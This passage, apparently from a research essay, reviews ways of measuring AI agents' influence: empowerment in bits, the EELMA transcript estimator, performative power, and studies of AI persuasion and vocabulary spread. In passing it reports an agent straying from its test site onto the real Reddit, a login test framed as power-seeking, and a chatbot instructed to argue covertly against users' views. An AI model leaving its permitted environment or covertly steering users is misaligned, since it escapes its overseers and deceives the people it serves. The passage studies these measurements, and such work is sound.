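| Each token of the command | $100{,}000^{8}$ | 133 |
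| The move | 4 | 2 |
| Whether to attempt the puzzle | 2 | 1 |

If the outcome is the position of the player and the boxes, the first three rows all give the same empowerment, at most 2 bits, because only the move affects the puzzle. The extra bits appear only if the outcome includes the text itself.

Defining actions too coarsely makes the empowerment estimate too low. If "send an email" counts as one action regardless of what the email contains, the calculation leaves out nearly everything the agent could do by sending one.

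### What counts as a state

An obvious candidate for the state is the context window, the text the model can read at a given moment. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this text includes the agent's earlier outputs and the environment's replies to them. *AgentRL* defines the state as the environment's state together with the context. Including the context makes sense for training, since the model's next output depends on it.

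Counting the context as part of the state makes empowerment useless for measuring influence. As long as everything the agent writes stays in the context, no two outputs lead to the same state, so empowerment always equals its upper limit. An agent whose tools are all disconnected would score the same as one that runs a power station if both could write the same number of tokens. The paper tape had the same effect on the agent that walked along a line.

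Even if we leave out the context and count only files, the private note still provides 16,600 bits. It is also unclear whether the files are outside the agent, since the agent that Nijkamp and colleagues built uses files as memory. If the boundary surrounds both the model and its files, saving a note has no effect on the environment and contributes 0 bits, but if it surrounds only the model, the note contributes all 16,600.

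*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind. One example is a learning program whose boundary could be drawn around its whole neural network or only the last few layers.

If we define the state as a website, or as the whole world, it includes outcomes that people care about. But a website also records trivial details, such as when the agent last logged in, and nobody can list the states of the world.

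### What counts as a step

Nijkamp and colleagues note that one can measure a task's length in actions, tokens or elapsed time. Their agent spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result. A timer woke its supervising model 211 times over eight of those days, about once every 55 minutes, and the agent did the work in 438 separate sessions. "Ten steps ahead" could therefore mean a few words if a step is a token, or about nine hours if a step is the interval between the supervising model's wake-ups.

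Fixing the horizon in seconds works less well for language-model agents than it did for the pendulum. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second can put about 3 million bits into files in an hour. Doubling the hardware's speed would double this figure without giving the agent any new way to affect other people.

Counting tokens has a different problem, because the number of tokens an agent writes in a given time varies. The person in charge of the ten-day project checked on it once a day. While waiting for an answer, the agent might write 100,000 tokens or none, so a horizon of 10,000 tokens could end before the answer arrived or long after it.

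### An environment that nobody can reset

The rules of a game provide the probabilities needed to calculate empowerment, but nobody knows these probabilities for an email to a supplier, because the reply depends on people and other programs. A researcher also cannot send a different email from the same starting point and compare the results, because the supplier has already read the first one.

Researchers can partly solve this by replaying an agent's work from an earlier moment. Zhang distinguishes feeding the same text back into the model, restoring the model's exact internal state, and restoring a saved copy of the environment. Feeding back the same text doesn't guarantee the same situation, because a file or web page may have changed. Even restoring a perfect copy of a website doesn't return its users to their earlier state.

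Records of past behaviour may not be enough either. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which we can illustrate with a server. Suppose an agent restarts the server exactly when a warning appears, which happens half the time. The log shows the restarts but not the warnings, and the server always works afterwards. At least three explanations fit:

- Restarting always works, but leaving the server alone fails when there is a warning.
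- Leaving the server alone always works, but restarting it fails when there is no warning.
- The server works whatever the agent does.

Zhang's proof shows that no method can use the log to tell the first two cases apart, so one can't tell whether restarting helps or harms. The third case is added here because its empowerment differs. If the agent had to act without seeing the warning, it would have 0.32 bits of empowerment over the server in either of the first two cases and none in the third.

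### Different words with the same meaning

Suppose an agent answers yes or no and can word each answer in 1,024 ways. It has 11 bits of empowerment over the text, but only 1 bit over the answer. If every string counts as a separate outcome, "It's Paris" differs from "The capital of France is Paris" just as much as it differs from "It's Madrid".

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a way to measure how unsure a model is by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other, and calculating the entropy of the groups. These groups could serve as the outcomes in an empowerment calculation, but existing grouping methods make serious errors. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested several on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A standard measure of sentence similarity gave contradictory answers an average score of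 0.91 out of 1, so using it could hide real influence. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave correct answers of different lengths an average of only 0.29, so using it would count differences in wording as influence.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groupings produced by different methods with a person's groupings. Three of the methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

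Hoche and colleagues did better by training a model that reads the question along with each answer. Existing methods gave better results with this model in 120 of 126 tests. The question matters because two answers can name the same capital but give different populations for it, and whether that difference counts depends on what was asked. But an agent's emails and files don't all answer one question, so someone has to decide which differences count.

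*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) makes that decision explicit. It suggests treating two texts as equivalent if a language model gives them the same score under a chosen prompt. Changing the prompt can reverse the result. For example, two emails that decline a dinner invitation, one politely and one with an insult, are equivalent for the caterer but not for the host. Equivalence is also hard to establish for computer code, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way.

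### A maximum that no trained model resembles

To reach the full 16,600 bits, the agent would have to write every possible sequence of 1,000 tokens equally often, almost all of which are gibberish. No trained model writes like this, whereas the lamp agent could reach its maximum by tossing a coin to choose between "on" and "off".

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens as models write. Training models to follow instructions typically reduced this number by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. With 1.2 plausible tokens, each token carries 0.26 bits. If that held throughout the note, the agent's response to a given prompt could carry at most 263 bits.

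The same model could still write almost any note if someone told it to. A user could paste in 1,000 random tokens and ask the agent to save them, and nearly all of their 16,600 bits might reach the file. But the user would have chosen the tokens, so attributing that influence to the agent alone would be misleading.

Prompts, memory and permissions also affect the calculation in different ways. Permissions change the channel itself, since the same command may delete a file from one account and produce an error message from another. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. They point out that the same model's impact can vary greatly with its tools and surroundings.

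A prompt that only changes the agent's choices leaves the capacity unchanged, but it can determine which actions the agent takes. Memory can affect both the capacity and the actions taken. A file adds possible outcomes, and a short context limits how the agent can respond to earlier events.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines a version of empowerment that maximizes over a chosen set of agents, whose actions, computing power or memory can be limited. For a language model, the set could be the model's behaviour under each prompt in a list. The empowerment value would then depend on the list, and someone who found a better prompt could raise the value without changing the model.

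### What the possible repairs give up

Rescaling does not solve these problems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an AI agent's impact by its empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1. They call values below 0.33 constrained and values of at least 0.67 comprehensive. Empowerment is measured in bits, so putting it on this scale requires dividing by a maximum. If that maximum is the upper limit set by the number of possible actions, the agent with the private note scores 1, which counts as comprehensive, while an agent that approves or rejects medicines by writing a single token scores 1/16.6, or 0.06, which counts as constrained.

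A more direct fix is to count only outcomes the researchers choose. If the only outcome is whether the medicine is on sale, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the note doesn't affect the score. But then researchers can't discover influence they hadn't thought of. For example, if another program read the note and acted on it, the calculation would miss the effect.

Grouping outcomes by meaning removes differences in wording but not trivial differences in content. For example, a note containing 50 ten-digit phone numbers can still carry 1,661 bits after this grouping, even if nobody ever calls any of the numbers.

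Researchers can also use the agent's actual behaviour instead of the maximum, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does. This excludes the gibberish, but the result no longer measures what the agent could do. An agent that always approves medicines would have no measured influence over the decision, like the agent that always turned the lamp on.

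Weighting outcomes by their importance would rank the medicine above the note. Turner and colleagues' power measure weights outcomes using a range of possible rewards, and Heitzig and Potham's uses a list of possible goals. Either score depends on which rewards or goals the researcher chose. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) adds that Turner and colleagues' measure gives a high score to a situation that brings large rewards whatever the agent does. Researchers can't avoid choosing rewards or goals by adding weights after calculating empowerment, because the total doesn't show which outcomes produced it.

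Once researchers have fixed all these choices, empowerment has a definite value, and they can sometimes put an upper limit on it without knowing how the environment responds. An agent that can only approve or reject 100 requests a day has at most 100 bits of empowerment per day, whatever its model or prompt, provided the timing of its answers has no effect. If it can also attach a 1,000-token comment to each decision, the limit rises to about 1.7 million bits per day. How much of that could become real influence depends on who reads the comments and how they respond.

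## Estimating influence from the transcripts of language-model agents

Song and colleagues avoid the gibberish notes by measuring only the influence an agent shows in its transcripts, the recorded sequences of its observations and actions. Their method, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), doesn't require goals or a list of possible actions or states. They propose it as a general measure of capability to use alongside benchmarks, which take a lot of work to build and can miss what an agent does outside the benchmark tasks.

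### One action and a random delay

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, in a form that comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024):

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(A_t;\,S_{t+K} \mid s_t)\right] \qquad P(K=k) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^k$$

Here $A_t$ is a single action and $S_{t+K}$ is the state after a random delay of $K$ steps. The agent's policy $\pi$ determines how often it takes each action and what it does during the delay. Channel capacity would instead use the most informative action probabilities. Effective empowerment is therefore a kind of lagged influence in which the agent continues to follow $\pi$ after the action.

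In the faulty lamp example, effective empowerment depends strongly on what the agent does after its first choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the delay averages nine steps. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to choose "on" or "off" has only 0.004 bits of effective empowerment, because later tosses override the first. If the agent instead tosses once and keeps repeating the result, the first choice carries 0.42 bits. The capacity is 0.531 bits for both agents.

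### From text to a number

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Pick a moment from a transcript, and record the observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and a later observation $o_*$ from the same transcript.
2. Use a language model to convert each text into an embedding, which a small network then compresses to 32 numbers.
3. Train two scores for how well a later observation fits what came before. The first score, $f$, uses the observation and the action, while the second, $g$, uses the observation alone. Each learns to pick out the true later observation from a batch of 256, in which the others are wrong.
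4. Subtract $g$ from $f$ and average the result over all the recorded moments.

This is contrastive estimation, so called because the scores learn by contrasting true examples with false ones. If training succeeds, the scores approach two logarithms:

$$f \approx \log_2\frac{P(o_* \mid o_t, a_t)}{P(o_*)} \qquad\qquad g \approx \log_2\frac{P(o_* \mid o_t)}{P(o_*)}$$

Subtracting them cancels $P(o_*)$, which would be very hard to calculate for whole web pages, and leaves what the action adds:

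$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}[f-g] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(o_* \mid o_t, a_t)}{P(o_* \mid o_t)}\right]$$

Suppose the lamp agent picks its button by tossing a coin, and we look one step ahead. If it presses "on" and the lamp is then lit, the difference is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If the lamp flips by itself and is then dark, the difference is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The lamp ends up in the chosen state 90% of the time, so the average difference is 0.531 bits.

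A single entry can therefore be negative, even though the true average over everything that might follow an action is never negative. EELMA's averages are sometimes negative because each score also contains an error that depends on the observation and, for $f$, on the action. These errors would disappear with perfect training and unlimited wrong examples, but with 256 candidates they may not cancel.

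Song and colleagues explain the negative values by calling the estimate a lower bound. Each score is a lower bound on its own quantity, but the estimate is the difference between two scores, so it can be too high or too low. In one comparison, the estimate averaged 0.149 bits for a game whose directly calculated value was 0.134, and 0.223 bits for another whose value was 0.295.

### Two text games

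Those games were Gridworld, in which an agent moves around a small grid containing boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which it moves disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The agents received text descriptions of the game and replied in text. Because the games have few states, Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment by counting how often each action led to each later state.

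EELMA's values for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the values obtained by counting, across three Gridworld layouts and the Tower of Hanoi. An agent enclosed by immovable boxes scored low, one with an open path scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored higher still. Illegal moves, which changed nothing, scored lower than legal ones.

When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the agent's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The available moves hadn't changed, so the capacity was the same. Letting the agent see its last three responses instead of none raised its effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. In all these comparisons, agents with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward.

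The results for varied wording are less clear. Song and colleagues had a language model rephrase the game states, which made simple counting fail because it treated each phrasing as a new state. They report that EELMA's root-mean-square error over states stayed small, at 0.048 bits in Gridworld and 0.127 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. But in their appendix, the average estimate for the rephrased Tower of Hanoi falls to 0.025 bits, when the counted value was 0.295 bits. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average over the same states, so the two results must come from different runs or weight the states differently. They conclude in the appendix that EELMA copes only partly with rephrasing.

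The results also depend on the embedding model and how it is adjusted. In rephrased Gridworld, the error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three embedding models, and the smallest model did best. Leaving the embedding model unadjusted gave an error of 0.107 bits, while retraining all of it, or only its last two layers, caused training to collapse.

### Websites and customer service

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites modelled on real ones. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. The games used models of similar age, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. All of these models are now old. The three OpenAI models completed only 5% to 17% of the WebArena tasks, depending on the model and website, so the results may not carry over to agents that usually succeed.

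Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes. These correlations are for three domains: the code-sharing site GitLab, the discussion site Reddit, and the management pages of an online shop. Song and colleagues found no relationship in the fourth domain, shopping itself, and suggest that the obstacle there was comparing prices rather than reaching the right page.

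They label these figures rank correlations, but the averages they publish for the three OpenAI models give exactly this range as ordinary correlations. Rank correlations for the same three models are less impressive, especially with the plain success rate:

| Domain | Ordinary correlation with reward | Rank correlation with reward | Rank correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
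| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shop management | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.5 | −1 |

Three models are far too few to establish a relationship in either direction. The last two columns differ mainly because of o3, which succeeded more often than GPT-4o in every domain except GitLab but took more steps in most of them. Its effective empowerment was lower than GPT-4o's in all four domains. The estimate may therefore reflect how quickly an agent progresses more than whether it succeeds.

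Pooling all four models and all four domains gives 16 points and a rank correlation of 0.39 with discounted reward. A second benchmark, τ-bench, has agents handle customer-service requests by calling tools. There, three sizes of Qwen2.5 in two domains give six points and a correlation of 0.71. Neither correlation reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but both are higher than those of the simpler measures Song and colleagues tried. One of these measures, the variety of states an agent visits, had correlations of 0.16 and −0.71.

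### High scores for weak agents

In τ-bench's airline domain, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. In the retail domain, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, effective empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages.

Varied outcomes raise mutual information only if the agent's actions predict them. An agent that wanders through unpredictable events therefore gains nothing, but an agent scores well if each of its different invalid calls reliably produces its own error message. By the definition, these agents did influence the text that came back, but that influence was as useless as the private note. Better estimation would therefore not remove the problem.

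On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly, but EELMA scored it about as high as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 transcripts, it had left the test site for outside pages, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as task-irrelevant control that inflates the score. But leaving the test environment matters when measuring an agent's reach, and task performance alone would have shown only a weak agent. Still, EELMA recorded that different pages appeared in the agent's browser, which is little evidence of what the agent could have done to those websites.

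*Scaling Empowered Agents* excludes irrelevant influence by restricting which variables count toward empowerment. In a survival game, it counts only the agent's inventory, because the agent could otherwise gain empowerment by learning to control its own hunger. The same approach could keep error messages out of EELMA's estimates.

### A successful login

Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimate rises when an agent gains access. They changed the shop-management site so that agents had to find a username and password and log in before starting their tasks. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o-mini never did, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 attempts.

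With scores averaged within each transcript, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. For passwords alone, the scores were 0.154 and −0.112 bits, a statistically significant difference. For usernames alone, the difference of 0.204 bits was not significant because there were only 22 invalid entries.

The contrast suggests that EELMA can flag important moments without anyone listing them beforehand. The size of the jump is less reliable. True values can't be negative, so the average for invalid passwords is wrong by at least 0.112 bits, an error almost as large as the score for valid ones. When every action counts equally, valid usernames also score higher than valid passwords (0.448 against 0.210 bits), although a username alone doesn't give access.

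The test shows that the score changes with the agent's access, whether or not the agent was supposed to have it. Song and colleagues present the test as a case study in power-seeking, but the tasks required the login, and the WebArena prompt they print identifies the page that lists the credentials.

### Goals as a hidden common cause

An action and a later state can also be related because both follow from the agent's goal. Suppose an operator orders the lamp agent either to keep the lamp lit or to keep it dark, and the agent first copies the order into a log that nobody reads. If the recorded observation doesn't include the order, the log entry predicts the lamp's later state, and EELMA would count the entry as influence even though deleting it wouldn't affect the lamp.

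The agents in these tests all had assigned goals, which EELMA ignores by design. This makes the method widely applicable but leaves the goals uncontrolled as a common cause of actions and outcomes. Where the environment allows it, researchers could separate an action's effect from the goal's by replaying a situation with the same goal and a different action.

The theory behind EELMA relies on goals linking actions to the future. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, for very long delays, effective empowerment sets a minimum for an agent's average reward. In the proof, a distant state can share information with the agent's actions only through the goal. The proof also assumes that rewards fall evenly across all states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent is more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. Because the result gives only a minimum,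 an agent with low effective empowerment could still earn a high reward.

Real goals aren't spread evenly, because most users want only a few pages of a website. *The Geometry of Empowerment* examines a related guarantee that states with high potential empowerment are good starting points for adapting to a new goal. The guarantee holds in worlds with separate states and evenly spread rewards. When rewards favour some directions over others, a state with high empowerment may not have this advantage.

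### Later work

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* comes closest to an outside test of EELMA. It adapted the contrastive method to simulated robots, and its maps of mazes were reasonable but noisy, showing only the coarser trends. Like any measure of actual behaviour, EELMA would also not count administrator rights that an agent has never used.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use effective empowerment to train a coding assistant that suggests how a program might continue. They reason that a programmer's next word can't carry more information about the program's future than the word's own entropy, so writing predictable text gives the programmer little influence. For each point in a program, their method finds the longest continuation that is sufficiently predictable according to a language model.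 It then trains the assistant to suggest that much and stop, which leaves the real decisions to the programmer.

When another language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate on coding problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant. In a study of 18 people, 14 preferred the new assistant to an untrained one, and participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained assistant's. The untrained assistant's suggestions were nearly twice as long, so people may just have liked shorter ones. The method also does not measure influence directly. Predictable text must carry little information about what follows, but unpredictable text may carry little too, since it could be a typing error.

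Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase a user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and exact objective. For example, it might move a box out of the user's way and block the bystander with it. Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's empowerment separately because an estimate of the assistant's own empowerment would not show who gained and who lost.

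### How much reach a transcript can show

Like the other discounted measures, EELMA's single figure does not show how far into the future an agent's influence extends. Estimating the influence separately at fixed delays, such as 1, 10 and 100 steps, would give a profile like the one for the lamp from the same transcripts. But the profile could not extend past the end of the transcripts. If an agent schedules a payment for next year and its transcript ends today, the estimate leaves out the payment itself.

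The estimate also depends on which tasks the agent received. If an agent receives only shopping tasks, for example, its transcripts can't be used to estimate its influence over a code repository. Song and colleagues added goals written by a language model because WebArena's own tasks did not produce enough transcripts. Their estimates settled with about half the data, which shows that they had enough transcripts of these kinds, but other kinds might give a different estimate.

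Although Song and colleagues define empowerment over the true state of the world, EELMA estimates it only from what the agent observes. Suppose two agents each send an email, and both transcripts end with the same confirmation that the message was sent. One email persuades its recipient to cancel a project, while the other recipient deletes the email unopened. EELMA could not distinguish these outcomes, because the transcripts look alike. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. *Epistemic Empowerment and Belief Curvature in LLM Agents* (MacDonald, 2026) proposes a version of empowerment for beliefs, but it concerns the language model's own beliefs, not its readers'.

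## Influence through human readers and large numbers of users

EELMA leaves out what people do after they read an agent's text, which may be where a language model has its largest effects. A reader might change their vote, give money or repeat a phrase. Each effect may be small, but the number of readers is very large. OpenAI's consumer product lead said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million. These counts leave out people who read a model's text elsewhere. More than two million businesses use OpenAI's models, according to a company blog post quoted by CTV News, and their customers may never open ChatGPT.

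### One message to a million readers

None of the information measures counts how many people an action affects. Suppose a model tosses a coin and then gives a million readers the same recommendation, for or against a policy. After a recommendation in favour, 50.5% of readers support the policy, and after one against it, 49.5% do. With $h$ again standing for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the information that each reader's opinion carries about the recommendation is:

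$$1 - h(0.495) \approx 0.00007 \text{ bits}$$

Together, the million opinions can carry at most 1 bit of information about the model's choice, because the model chose only between yes and no. Yet about 10,000 more people support the policy after one recommendation than after the other.

Now suppose the model tosses a separate coin for each reader. The choices are independent, so the bits add up to about 72. Reversing every recommendation would still change about 10,000 opinions.

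| Readers | Opinions that depend on the choice | Bits, one shared message | Bits, separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | more than 0.99 | 7.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 72 |

If all readers receive the same message, a poll of 100,000 of them leaves almost no doubt about which recommendation they received. Polling another 900,000 therefore adds less than a hundredth of a bit of information, even though the message changes 9,000 opinions among them.

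Measuring influence in bits also gives extra weight to strong effects. For small shifts in opinion, the information per reader grows with the square of the shift, so a 2-point shift carries four times as many bits as a 1-point shift but changes only twice as many opinions.

### Performative power

A measure from research on digital platforms does count people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to know how far a company can steer the people who use its algorithms, without first having to define its market. They define its performative power as the largest average change it could cause across a population:

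$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(z_i,\,z_i^f\right)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in the population, and $f$ is any action open to the company, such as changing an algorithm. For each person $i$, $z_i$ is some current fact about them, $z_i^f$ is what that fact would be if the company took action $f$, and $d$ is the distance between the two. The maximum selects the action with the largest average effect.

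In the example of the shared recommendation, let $z_i$ be the probability that reader $i$ supports the policy. Switching from one recommendation to the other changes $z_i$ by 0.01 for every reader, so $P$ is 0.01 among the readers. Because $P$ is an average, it reflects breadth only if the population also includes people who don't use the system. In a country of 10 million, $P$ is 0.001 if a million people read the recommendation and 0.01 if everyone does. Multiplying $P$ by the population gives 10,000 opinions in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

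Like empowerment, performative power takes a maximum over possible actions, so it measures what a company could do. It counts only changes in a chosen outcome, measured by a chosen distance, whereas empowerment counts any distinguishable effect. If the outcome is public opinion, a model's private notes add nothing to its performative power.

To apply it to a deployed language model, researchers could proceed as follows:

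1. Choose a population, an outcome such as support for a policy, and a date on which to measure it.
2. List the changes the developer could make, for example to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.
3. Assign users at random to the current version or a changed one, and compare their average outcomes.
4. Multiply the difference by the share of the population that uses the model.

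The result is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, because some untested change might have a larger effect. Comparing averages can also hide changes. If a model makes half its users more supportive of a policy and the other half equally less supportive, average support stays the same, but both shifts add to $P$. Whether they should cancel depends on the question. They cancel in a referendum, but they shouldn't if the concern is that a company is changing people's minds at all.

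*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of this field, gives an example that estimates how much Google can influence a shopping site's visitors through its search rankings. In online experiments, consistently ranking the top result lower diverted up to 66% of its traffic. Suppose that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, that the site is in one of the top two places for 70% of those visits, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than 66%. Google can then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search visitors. Influence on this scale requires both a strong effect on each user and a large market share.

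In simple market models, Hardt and colleagues found that a company has more performative power if it can treat each user differently and less if users have alternatives. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, their performative power can fall to zero. The researchers caution that power is not the same as harm, because the definition doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad for the people it affects.

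### How far a conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much a model can change one reader's mind. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

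The AI models moved agreement about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points, and ordinary members of the public moved it 4.7. The models seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

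Another experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The models' effect on a new decision about donating was undetectable after about four and a half months. Lagged influence on a person, like the lamp's, depends on which outcome one follows, because the charity still had the money from the first donation regardless of what the donors later thought.

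### Covert argument in everyday use

These participants were taking part in a study and had agreed to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for a further eight weeks:

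- For one group, the chatbot argued covertly against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- A second group used the chatbot without this instruction.
- A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero. When opinion is split about evenly, a 21-point difference carries about 0.032 bits per person, roughly 440 times as much as a 1-point difference.

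One reason for the weak effect was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added news stories and suggested topics to make it more likely to come up. Low exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

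The two results correspond to different sets of actions in the definition of performative power. A company can change its system prompt at any time, and the covert result estimates what one such change would achieve. The company can't make users sit through an argument about basic income, so the 21-point result doesn't measure its power over them in ordinary use. Users can also leave, and the group that received covert arguments was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

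Even a weak effect could change many opinions. If a covert instruction moved all 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by 1 point, it would change 12 million opinions. An open conversation that moved users by 21 points would need to reach about 57 million people, under 5% of users, to do the same. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, because the experiment covered one little-discussed policy in three US states. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, but they add that a company could train a model to be more persuasive than their instruction made it.

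### Words that spread from models to people

Language models also influence how people write and speak, even when no one requests it. Writing is weak evidence of this influence because a model may have written the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

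Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a model finish the second halves of news sentences and noted which words it used far more often than the human writers had. He then measured how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Journalists may have picked up the words, or they may have pasted in text from a chatbot, and the counts don't show which.

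In unscripted speech, people mostly can't paste in text from a language model. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyses 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. The researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used especially often, if ChatGPT had never appeared. They based the estimate on a combination of other words whose use had previously followed the same trend. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more often than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. There was no such rise in sports podcasts.

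The effect on "delve" later reversed, and use of the word fell to about 15% below the estimate. By then it had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Other words that the models favoured, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common. A model's influence on language can therefore last longer for some words than for others.

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot alone could have this effect. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

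### What the effect is compared with

Every figure so far depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the donation experiment, the AI model raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat, but only about 15 pence more than a professional fundraiser. The first figure applies to a charity that would otherwise have contacted nobody, and the second to one that would have hired fundraisers. In the shared recommendation example, 10,000 opinions depend on which side the model takes. If readers would have split evenly without a recommendation, recommending either side changes only about 5,000 opinions.

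The choice of comparison also determines whose effect is being measured. Suppose a campaigner asks a model to write a leaflet, and the leaflet wins 100 votes. The campaigner's own leaflet would have won 80, so using the model added 20 votes. A leaflet from a rival model would have won 95, so using this model instead of the rival added 5.

| What would have happened instead | Votes that depend on the difference |
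|---|---|
| No leaflet | 100 |
| The campaigner writes the leaflet | 20 |
| The campaigner uses the rival model | 5 |

The 100 votes measure the effect of the campaigner's decision to produce a leaflet, the 20 measure the effect of using a model, and the 5 measure the effect of choosing this model over its rival. These effects overlap, so adding them up would count some votes more than once. If the developer had trained its model to refuse such requests, the difference would have been 20 votes if the campaigner then wrote the leaflet without a model, or 5 if the campaigner used the rival.

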